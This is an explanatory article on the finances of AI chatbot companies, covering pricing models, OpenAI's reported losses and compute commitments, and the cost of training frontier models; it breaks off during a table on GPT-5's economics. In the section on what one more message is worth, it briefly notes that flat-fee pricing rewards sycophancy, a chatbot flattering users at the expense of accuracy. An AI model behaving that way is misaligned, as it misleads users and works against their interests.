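# Why subscription-funded AI products are under pressure to make a profit, and what a sharp fall in AI valuations would mean for labs

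## How chatbot companies earn and spend money

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Newer products such as Meta's Muse and SpaceX's Grok Bot also act as agents, browsing websites, drafting emails or making purchases for the user. Each product runs on an AI model, which a company trains by using specialised chips to process very large amounts of data. A lab is a company that trains its own leading models, and a frontier model is one that is among the most capable in existence when it is released.

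An ordinary software firm can sell another copy of a word processor at almost no cost, but an AI lab has to pay for the chips and electricity its chatbot uses for every answer. Rivals also overtake the lab's model within months, so it has to pay for a new and usually more expensive model while it is still selling the old one. Most labs therefore spend more than they earn. Investors make up the difference and expect profits later.

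### Three sources of revenue

OpenAI earns money in all the ways now common in the industry. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, lists subscriptions, charges that rise with use, and advertising.

A customer with a flat-fee subscription pays the same each month for ten messages as for a thousand, although the provider usually caps use. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, and Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity all settled on the same price, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Plus vs. Pro*, written after OpenAI added a $200 plan. For three years these $20 payments made up most of OpenAI's revenue, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*.

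Under usage-based pricing, the provider charges for the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out, measured in pieces of words called tokens. Most of the customers are businesses and software developers, who connect their own programs to the model. *How Anthropic makes money*, Lauricella's interview with the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens in and $25 per million tokens out, and the larger Fable 5 at twice as much. A request of 1,000 tokens with a reply of 500 would cost an Opus 5 customer 1.75 cents.

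Advertising lets a provider earn money from people who pay nothing. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. A provider can also earn commissions on what free users buy. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund its free agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

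### Two large costs

Inference means running a finished model to answer users, and its cost grows with use. Agents have raised that cost sharply because they work through many steps, while a chatbot gives one reply. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026, and the head of ChatGPT's consumer business told Forlini (2026) that each Dot has its own cloud computer (*Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

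The other large cost is research and training, which a lab must pay for before it earns revenue from the results. Training is the computation that produces a model. The cost also includes researchers, experiments and failed training runs, and it doesn't fall if few customers sign up. Labs must reserve computing capacity, or compute, before they know what demand will be. Friar writes that labs make these commitments years in advance, and that OpenAI tries to limit the risk by releasing money in stages as demand appears. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing lists purchase agreements of $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure.

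### An invented subscription

Suppose a company sells a plan for $20 a month, each message costs it 1 cent to serve, and 5% of its users pay. The 5% is based on ChatGPT, where about 35 million people, or roughly 5% of weekly users, paid for a plan in July 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), which relays an unnamed source's account. The other figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

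If 5% pay, 19 free users stand behind every subscriber. A subscriber who sends 300 messages a month costs the company $3. The 19 free users send 50 messages each, which costs another $9.50. That leaves $7.50 of the $20 towards research, training and everything else. For a subscriber who sends *m* messages, the sum left over is

20 − 0.01 × (*m* + 19 × 50) dollars.

The profit on a subscriber falls to zero at 1,050 messages. A subscriber who sends 3,000 costs $30 to serve, so the company loses $19.50 instead of earning $7.50. Profits from lighter users can cover some subscribers like that, but if more than about 28% send that many messages, the plan loses money even before research spending.

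Growing use by ordinary customers has a similar effect. ChatGPT users send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to an OpenAI post reported in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). If everyone in the invented example did the same, with no one leaving and no change in price, the subscriber would cost $4.50 and the free users $14.25, and the $7.50 left over would shrink to $1.25.

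SpaceX's Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October 2026, twice as many as in September, and they were using it more each week (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). On 1 November, a user complained to Elon Musk that a usage allowance had run out four days early. Musk answered that the cost of serving the product had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

Labs can escape these losses by making each message cheaper, and they have done this quickly. OpenAI at first offered Dots only on its $100 plan. In November it began sending some of their tasks to a smaller model, and on 2 December it opened Dots to subscribers at $20. The company's explanation, reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, is that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does the harder everyday tasks at about one-seventh of the earlier cost, a figure from OpenAI's own test. A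 sevenfold saving would turn the heavy subscriber in the example from a loss of $19.50 into a surplus of more than $14, if the customer's use stayed the same. It seldom does, because cheaper agents run for longer and take on more work, so it's hard to say whether unit costs will ever fall faster than use grows.

### What one more message is worth

The incentives show most clearly in a single extra message, which costs the invented company 1 cent whoever sends it.

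Under a flat fee, the message brings in no extra revenue, so the company loses 1 cent on it. The company gains when the customer renews, and gains a little more if that customer doesn't use the product much. It therefore has an incentive to satisfy people in few messages, but also to cap use, shorten replies and quietly switch to smaller models, a change customers may find hard to detect.

This incentive against heavy use is weaker than it looks, because people cancel products they do not use. A subscriber who stays for another year pays $240 and costs $36 to serve, a gain of $204. A hundred extra messages cost $1, so they pay for themselves if they raise the chance of that renewal by half a percentage point. Friar welcomes deeper and more persistent use, arguing that habit makes income predictable. A flat fee therefore gives a company a reason to care about engagement (how often and how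 long people use a product, and whether they return) as a means to renewal. It also gives the company a reason to care about approval, because a customer who feels flattered may renew as readily as one whom the chatbot has helped. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Under usage-based pricing, each extra message adds to profit instead of reducing it. If the company charges 2 cents for the message, it earns 1 cent, and a customer who sends ten times as many messages brings in ten times the profit. This pricing rewards work that uses many tokens, such as long documents, long replies and agents that run all night. In principle it also rewards padding, but customers see the bill, and business customers employ people to question it. Lauricella describes companies whose spending went from nothing to $10 million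 because individual developers used as much as they liked, and Rolfes mentions Uber as one that reportedly balked at the total. Rolfes expects Anthropic to move towards charging for each completed task. The provider would then again have a reason to avoid wasting tokens, since the price of a task would be fixed and the provider would bear the extra cost.

If advertising brings in 2 cents a message, a free user who sends 50 messages brings in $1 and costs 50 cents. The 19 free users behind each subscriber, who used to cost $9.50, now earn the company $9.50 after costs, and every further message adds a cent. The company therefore earns more when free users stay longer and return more often. It probably also earns more from some subjects than others, since a conversation about running shoes is closer to a purchase than one about grief. Friar writes that options have real value to people who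 are close to a decision, provided that they are clearly labelled and useful.

Actual advertising income is still far below 2 cents a message. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is less than a dollar a year for each of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT without paying, though the average is higher among those who see advertisements.

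These predictions are all based on prices, but reputation, regulators and the views of its staff can push a company in the opposite direction. Three episodes help test the predictions: the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT, and the history of Character.AI and Inflection, two consumer chatbot companies that gave up training frontier models.

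### Reading a lab's accounts

Five financial terms recur in discussions of whether labs can cover their costs, and the invented company can illustrate them all. Suppose it averaged one million subscribers over a year, with 19 free users for each subscriber.

The company's revenue was $240 million, and serving all its users cost $150 million. That left $90 million, so its *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 37.5%. It also spent $290 million on research, training and administration, which resulted in an *operating loss* of $200 million, the amount by which its running costs exceeded revenue. In the same year, it paid $100 million for chips that it will use for several years. Accountants spread that cost over those later years, but the company has already spent the cash, so its *cash burn*, the amount by which cash spent exceeded cash received,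 was $300 million.

By December the company had 1.5 million subscribers and took in $30 million that month. Multiplying that monthly revenue by twelve gives a *run rate* of $360 million, 50% more than the company's revenue for the year. Finally, an investor paid $500 million for new shares that make up a tenth of the company. That price implies a *valuation* of $5 billion for the whole company.

People can disagree about what each of the terms covers. If the invented company counted the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense, its gross margin would rise from 37.5% to 85%, but its operating loss would not change. Profit can also differ greatly from cash flow. SpaceX's AI division reported an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion for the third quarter of 2026, Osmonbekov writes, while the company spent $16.4 billion on AI equipment and buildings.

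Run rates deserve the most care, because they turn one good month into a year. Anthropic's figure of more than $65 billion in July 2026 meant about $5.4 billion a month, by Rolfes's calculation, and said nothing about whether customers would keep spending at that pace. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore. (OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter, in the figures it gave investors, was above $10.9 billion.)

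### Why investors pay for losses

Investors can justify funding a loss because inference costs rise with every customer, while training a model costs the same whether one million people use it or a hundred million. The invented company keeps $90 a year from each subscriber after serving costs, so about 3.2 million subscribers would cover its $290 million of research and other spending. With more, it would make a profit. An investor who believes the subscribers will come can regard today's loss as the cost of reaching that scale before competitors do.

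The calculation's weak point is its assumption that research spending stays constant. If the next model doubles that spending, the company needs 6.4 million subscribers to break even. If the company doesn't build the next model, its customers may leave for a rival that did. Before the prospectus appeared, Rolfes estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% and thought the company would need something like 70% to survive its commitments.

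Friar bases the optimistic case on OpenAI's own growth. The company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023 (labs measure data centres by the electric power they draw), 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its run rate rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar concludes that revenue follows compute, and that more compute would have brought faster growth. The figures are equally consistent with compute following revenue, since a company with more customers buys more capacity. OpenAI's run rate was about $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years, so by this measure growing tenfold had not made the business noticeably more efficient at turning compute into revenue.

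A valuation combines these expectations into one number. Suppose investors believe that the hypothetical company will make an annual profit of $500 million in five years, and that it will then be worth 20 times that, or $10 billion. If they want a return of 15% a year, they can pay about $5 billion for it today. If they come to expect only half the profit, they will pay about $2.5 billion. If they keep their forecast but want 25% a year because the company looks riskier, they will pay about $3.3 billion. A change in investors' expectations can move the price this far even if the company loses no subscribers, because very little of the price depends on its present business.

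### Plans, prices and users in late 2026

Consumer plans now cost from nothing to $500 a month. The ChatGPT prices below come from CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* (2026), as recorded on 10 October, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* confirms the three highest. The Claude prices come from AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* (2026), and Anthropic publishes the allowances.

| Plan | US price per month | Terms |
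|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | Limited use, with advertising |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | More messages, may carry advertising |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Stronger models, includes Dots since December |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Larger allowances, fastest service at $500 |
| Claude Free | $0 | Limited use |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Standard paid allowance |
| Claude Max | $100 | Five times the Pro allowance |
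| Claude Ultra | $200 | Ten times the weekly Pro allowance |

In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), the company said that Plus and the plans above it would stay free of advertising.

Each Anthropic plan has a flat fee, but heavy users pay roughly in proportion to their use, because five times the price buys five times the use and ten times the price buys ten times the weekly use. Both companies also sell credits to paying customers who use up their allowance, and Claude Pro subscribers must buy credits to use Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. These rules are aimed at customers like the loss-making subscriber with 3,000 messages. Competition limits how strictly a lab can apply them. On 29 September OpenAI told some subscribers to its $200 plan that it would reduce their allowance, but it has since cancelled the reduction and doubled the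 allowances for coding and office work on the $100 and $500 plans.

OpenAI, whose user and subscriber figures are unaudited, said in early December that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, notes that the new total includes business plans, while the 50 million OpenAI announced in February covered only consumers. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI had counted another 9 million paying business users in February, so the fair comparison is probably with 59 million, which means subscriptions grew by about 70% rather than doubling.

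No other provider has disclosed that many paying users. Muse attracted 10 million users between its launch on 8 September and Meta's earnings call in late October, but none of them pay for it. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse was costly to run and that Meta expected to make its computing ten times as efficient within a year.

About one ChatGPT user in twelve now pays. With 11 free users per subscriber instead of 19, the invented company would keep $11.50 of each $20 monthly subscription, up from $7.50. But Muppidi reports that OpenAI expected its $8 plan to drive consumer subscriptions to 122 million this year. At the same invented costs, the company would lose 50 cents a month on each $8 subscriber unless advertising covered the loss. OpenAI has not disclosed how many of its 100 million subscribers are on the cheaper plans.

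## OpenAI's accounts, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish accounts. Most of what outsiders know about its costs comes from audited statements for 2024 and 2025 that leaked to Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the company. Zitron (2026) published the main figures in June in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times confirmed them with people who knew the company's finances.

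Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on the leaked numbers. One good reason to believe them is that they contradict Zitron's own earlier work, in which he argued that the press greatly inflated OpenAI's sales and put its revenue for the first half of 2025 at just $2.27 billion. Those claims are very hard to defend given audited revenue of $13 billion for the year, as Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* points out. The evidence for 2026 is weaker because it consists of unaudited figures from OpenAI's investor presentations and from unnamed people.

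### Revenue and costs

The amounts below are in billions of dollars. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of serving customers.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
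| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Revenue grew three and a half times in a year, and OpenAI kept a larger share of each dollar after the cost of serving its customers. But research cost $13.6 billion more than gross profit in 2025. Sales and marketing costs grew fivefold and also slightly exceeded gross profit. If OpenAI had done no research in 2025 and still kept every customer, it would have lost about $1.7 billion.

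Half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing. Microsoft charged $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models, and $6.05 billion that OpenAI recorded under cost of revenue. OpenAI also received money from its backers. SoftBank, a large shareholder, paid it $867 million in 2025, nearly 7% of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft paid it $303 million.

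### From the operating loss to the net loss

Many headlines gave OpenAI's 2025 loss as $38.5 billion, nearly twice its operating loss. Most of the difference comes from how investors held their stakes before OpenAI restructured in late 2025 as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Until then, they held rights that could later convert into shares. US accounting rules treat such rights as debts, which a company must revalue as its own value changes.

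OpenAI recorded $41.55 billion of losses in 2025 without any money leaving the company, because investors held rights to stakes in it and those rights rose in value as investors came to think OpenAI was worth far more. For example, if an investor pays $1 billion for a right to a tenth of a company worth $10 billion and the company's value rises to $30 billion, the right is worth $3 billion and the company records a $2 billion loss. Under OpenAI's old structure, a collapse in its valuation would have appeared in the accounts as a gain. The charge is unlikely to recur now that OpenAI has restructured, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report.

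Adding the revaluation to the operating loss gives $62.5 billion, which interest and other small items reduce to $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $17.87 billion of the loss to "noncontrolling members capital" and $3.95 billion to "redeemable noncontrolling interests", which left $38.53 billion for the company itself. Noncontrolling interests are normally outside owners' stakes in parts of a group, and those owners bear their share of the loss on paper. OpenAI had also removed $3.74 billion from its 2024 loss this way, and Zitron found it unclear how the company arrived at that figure.

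The Financial Times also reported a much smaller loss of about $8 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) treats this as the loss without the revaluation and as the better guide to the underlying business, but removing the revaluation only reduces the $60.35 billion loss to about $19 billion. Getting to $8 billion also requires removing about $11 billion of other non-cash costs, including shares given to staff and computing credits from Microsoft. These are still real costs, because giving shares to staff leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company (dilution), and a company that runs out of credits has to pay cash for computing.

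The $8 billion is a useful measure of cash and matches OpenAI's cash burn for 2025. It also explains why earlier reports showed smaller losses. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described company documents in which OpenAI expected to spend $22 billion that year on sales of $13 billion, or $1.69 for every dollar of revenue. The audited figure, which includes non-cash costs, was $2.60.

### Where the cost of free users goes

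More than 90% of ChatGPT users pay nothing, so the 43% gross margin is hard to interpret without knowing whether OpenAI records the cost of answering their queries under cost of revenue or marketing. If that cost is in cost of revenue, OpenAI's margin on paying customers alone must be well above 43%.

OpenAI has not said whether it counts free use as a cost of service or as a marketing expense, and practice varies. Someone who runs an inference company told the programmer simonw in an online discussion that free use is usually counted under sales and marketing, as a cost of winning customers. Epoch AI, a research group, included computing for both free and paying users when it estimated the cost of running OpenAI's models. PitchBook (2026) also treats free use as part of the cost of service, and estimates that cost at $2.9 billion for 910 million free users.

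Only $527 million of the Microsoft bill appears under sales and marketing. If free use cost anything near $2.9 billion, and if most of it ran on Microsoft's machines, OpenAI must have recorded most of that cost elsewhere, probably in the cost of revenue. Taking $2.9 billion out of that line leaves $4.6 billion for serving paying customers, a margin of 65%. That is close to OpenAI's internal "compute margin", the share of revenue left after running models for paying users, which rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*.

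However, some inference costs seem to be missing from the audited cost of revenue. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion, $0.9 billion more than the entire audited figure. Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reported a gross margin of 33% for 2025, which implies direct costs of about $8.8 billion.

The two sets of figures show the margin moving in opposite directions. Muppidi reports that it fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, while the audited figures imply a rise from 28% to 43%. The Decoder reports that inference costs quadrupled in 2025 because demand exceeded OpenAI's plans and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. The audited cost of revenue, however, less than tripled. OpenAI may therefore have recorded a smaller share of its inference costs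 under cost of revenue in 2025 than in 2024, in which case some of the apparent improvement is due to a change in bookkeeping.

The safer figure for the whole service, including free users, is 33%. For paying customers alone, 65% to 70% is plausible for late 2025.

An average margin can also conceal losses on the heaviest users. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was losing money on its $200 plan, then a month old, because subscribers used it much more than expected. OpenAI's compute margin was above 50% at about that time, so paying customers on average more than covered the cost of computing, even though those on the most expensive plan did not. That may no longer be true of the plan, because OpenAI has since cut the cost of answering a message and rearranged its top plans. It hasn't published a profit or loss for any single plan.

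### Results and forecasts in 2026

OpenAI's losses have grown this year, but more slowly than its revenue. The first-quarter figures below come from Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, which draws on a report by The Information. The later figures come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which cites investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. All the figures exclude share-based pay.

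| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $7.0 billion | $1.22 |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

The three losses total $28 billion excluding pay in shares, already more than the operating loss for all of 2025, which included it. Including share pay, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, so share pay cost OpenAI about $2.6 billion that quarter. Bloomberg attributed the jump in third-quarter revenue to new models, a push into agents and aggressive price cuts.

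OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). 杨's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), adds that the company burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves more than $41 billion for the other three. The summary lists agreements to buy computing as a main cause, along with the development of a custom chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device.

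OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, including nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter, and has told investors to expect about $105 billion in 2027. That would require an average of about $26 billion a quarter in 2027, twice what it expects in the last quarter of 2026. It held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, mostly from the $122 billion it had raised earlier in the year, and was still trying to close another funding round in early December.

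### Consumers and businesses

For most of the time it has sold chatbots, OpenAI relied mainly on consumer subscriptions. Landymore reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that sales to businesses now bring in most of its revenue. Sacra also puts the business share above 50%. Neither gives an exact split, and the audited figures Zitron published do not break revenue down by customer type.

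OpenAI's revenue shifted quickly toward businesses over the summer. By mid-August, its total run rate had grown 35% since the start of the quarter and its business run rate had grown 50%, according to Sacra. If businesses supplied half of the revenue at the start, their share must have risen to about 56%, and the rest of the revenue must have grown by 20%. This suggests that consumer revenue was still growing, but much more slowly than business revenue. Advertising remains a small part of the total.

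Business revenue is not necessarily more secure. PitchBook puts OpenAI's retention of business customers at 88% and finds that 41% of subscribers leave within a year. Businesses are more likely to stay, but investors in ordinary software companies look for more than 120% on a related measure, which compares what last year's customers spend this year with what they spent last year. A result above 100% means that increased spending by customers who stay more than replaces the revenue lost from those who leave. A company that must double its quarterly revenue within about a year would find that much easier if its existing customers spent more.

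### What OpenAI has promised to spend on compute

OpenAI and its partners have given several totals for its computing plans, and they cover different things.

| When | Total | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | Commitments for computing, as described by Altman on X | About eight years |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Target for spending on compute | To 2030 |
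| July 2026 | about $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |

OpenAI presented the February target as a more moderate plan. Five months later, it prepared a presentation for a computing deal that gave a figure 43% higher. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that "infrastructure" may include items that the February target left out, so part of the increase could come from a difference in definitions.

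The fall from $1.4 trillion was also smaller than it looked, because the period became shorter. The original plan averaged $175 billion a year over eight years. The February target averages $120 billion a year if it covers the five years from 2026, and the July figure averages $171 billion, so the February reduction had nearly disappeared by July. This comparison is rough because OpenAI plans to grow every year, so an eight-year plan would put more of its cost after 2030.

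Another total covers only agreements to buy computing, which OpenAI expected earlier this year to cost about $750 billion by 2030. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) describes that sum as commitments. A company short of money can lower a spending target by announcing a new one, but a signed agreement may still oblige it to pay for computers it no longer needs.

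OpenAI lowered its forecast cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its computing plans grew. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. A partner borrows to build a data centre and OpenAI pays to use it over the following years, so the construction cost never passes through OpenAI's own cash flow. OpenAI still needs revenue to make those payments, and the July plan assumes $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times this year's revenue. If that revenue doesn't come, the partners and their lenders share the loss.

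### Whether OpenAI could stop losing money

Optimists see OpenAI's loss as a choice, because the company already earns more from its customers than it spends serving them and puts the surplus, along with a great deal of investors' money, into better models. Research spending is also falling relative to revenue, from $2.11 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.47 in 2025. If OpenAI held its spending on research, marketing and administration at the 2025 level, it would break even with revenue of about $62 billion at a 43% margin, or about $80 billion at a 33% margin. Its revenue forecast for 2027 is well above both figures.

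Pessimists reply that OpenAI cannot freeze that spending without losing customers to its rivals. In 2025 the company's revenue rose by $9.4 billion, while its research costs rose by $11.4 billion. An individual model may still earn back what it cost, but the company could lose money overall if it must always pay for a more expensive successor.

OpenAI's own forecasts mostly support the pessimists. Revenue plus cash burn, a rough measure of what a company spends, rises from about $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027. OpenAI therefore expects to be well past the optimists' break-even point next year and still burn $40 billion. It also seems to expect the burn to continue for some time. If the July forecast of $278 billion in total burn still holds, subtracting the $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. The optimists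 can fairly answer that the burn is shrinking relative to revenue, from $1.29 per dollar of revenue this year to 38 cents next year, and that much of the money pays for capacity that will earn revenue later.

These forecasts depend on revenue tripling. If it only doubled, to $70 billion, and payments stayed at $145 billion, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027, about three-quarters of the cash it held at the end of September. It could cut research and marketing, but its agreements to buy computing power limit how much it could save within a year.

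## What a frontier model costs, and whether GPT-5 earned it back

It is hard to check whether a model earns back its cost, because labs report spending by year rather than by model and spend most of the money before the final training run begins.

### What the money buys

Researchers first train many small models to find which designs, data and settings work. They then test the promising choices in larger models. Some of these runs fail, and others produce models that the lab never sells. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said a lab wants to be sure of its method before it pays for a long run.

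The final run starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In later stages it learns from example answers and from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. These later stages need their own data, including the work of paid experts and simulated tasks.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's development costs for 2025 at about $15 billion, made up of $8.3 billion for computing, $4.6 billion for staff, and about $1 billion each for data and everything else. The audited figure is $19.2 billion, so some of these estimates are probably too low.

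The final training run accounts for a small share even of computing costs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, based on investor documents that journalists had seen. Epoch estimated that the final runs of OpenAI's released models, including later rounds of training, would have cost about $500 million at market rental rates, or 10% of the research and development total.

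That share is a rough estimate. For GPT-4.5, the researchers assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of those ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give almost $1.2 billion. But even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Like OpenAI, two much smaller Chinese developers used most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. Final runs took about 12% of the total at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which examined figures the companies had to disclose when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

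### How fast the cost grows

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the standard history. It estimates the cost of the final training run for 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. That cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive run, for GPT-4, cost an estimated $40 million.

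That sum looks small because the method counts only the value the chips lose during the run. The chips used for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but they remained useful afterwards. Renting the same capacity would have cost roughly twice the method's estimates. Including experiments and failed attempts raised GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely.

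By these figures, the final run accounted for nearly half of GPT-4's computing cost, compared with a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The 2024 figure covers all research, including work that led to no product, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that experiments have become a larger part of the cost.

The newest estimates show faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The computing used in a frontier training run has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but costs have grown more slowly because chips deliver about 49% more computing per dollar each year.

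The cost of the most expensive known training run has grown more slowly than that. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart with data to July 2026, shows a rise of about tenfold in the little over three years since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is roughly a doubling each year. One reason is that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Cottier and colleagues expected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027, and that date now looks early for the runs that outsiders can estimate. Total spending on computing has grown faster than the cost of the known runs. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

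### Each model as a separate company

In an August 2025 podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a lab's annual losses can hide a series of profitable models. Dubach quotes the argument at length in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. In Amodei's example, a lab trains a model each year and sells it during the next.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
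|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The 2023 model cost $100 million and earned $200 million, and its successor cost $1 billion and earned $2 billion. If each model were a company, its investors would have doubled their money. The lab's losses still grow tenfold, because every year it develops a new model that costs ten times as much as the last.

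The example works for any rate of growth. Suppose each model costs *g* times as much as the one before it and earns *r* times its own cost in the following year. If the last model cost *C*, the lab takes in *rC* and spends *gC*, so its result for the year is

(*r* − *g*) × *C*.

With *r* at 2 and *g* at 10, the lab loses eight times what its last model cost. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, it would lose 1.5 times what that model cost. It makes a profit only when a new model costs less than twice as much as the last one.

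This version leaves out the cost of serving customers. Amodei included it in an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, in which a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. The model makes a profit of $2 billion. But in the year it brings in that revenue, the lab also spends $10 billion on the next model, so the lab loses $7 billion that year. Amodei called the figures stylised and said they did not describe Anthropic.

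In the same interview, Amodei argued that a lab's profit depends mainly on how well it predicts demand. Suppose a lab buys $100 billion of computing for a year and plans to use half for customers and half for training. If the customers' half brings in $150 billion, the lab makes a $50 billion profit. But if customers need only $30 billion of computing, revenue falls to $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, though its researchers have $70 billion of computing to use. A lab that underestimates demand makes high profits but has too little computing left for research.

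The arithmetic is correct, but Amodei assumes that models earn a multiple of their cost, so the calculation can't show that real ones do. He also has an obvious interest in investors believing they do.

### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tested the claim on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, which Epoch AI published in January 2026 and revised in March. OpenAI's reported finances cover the whole company, so the researchers could not isolate one model. They counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from the model's release on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. This "bundle" included GPT-5.1 and older models such as GPT-4o.

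| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and support the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

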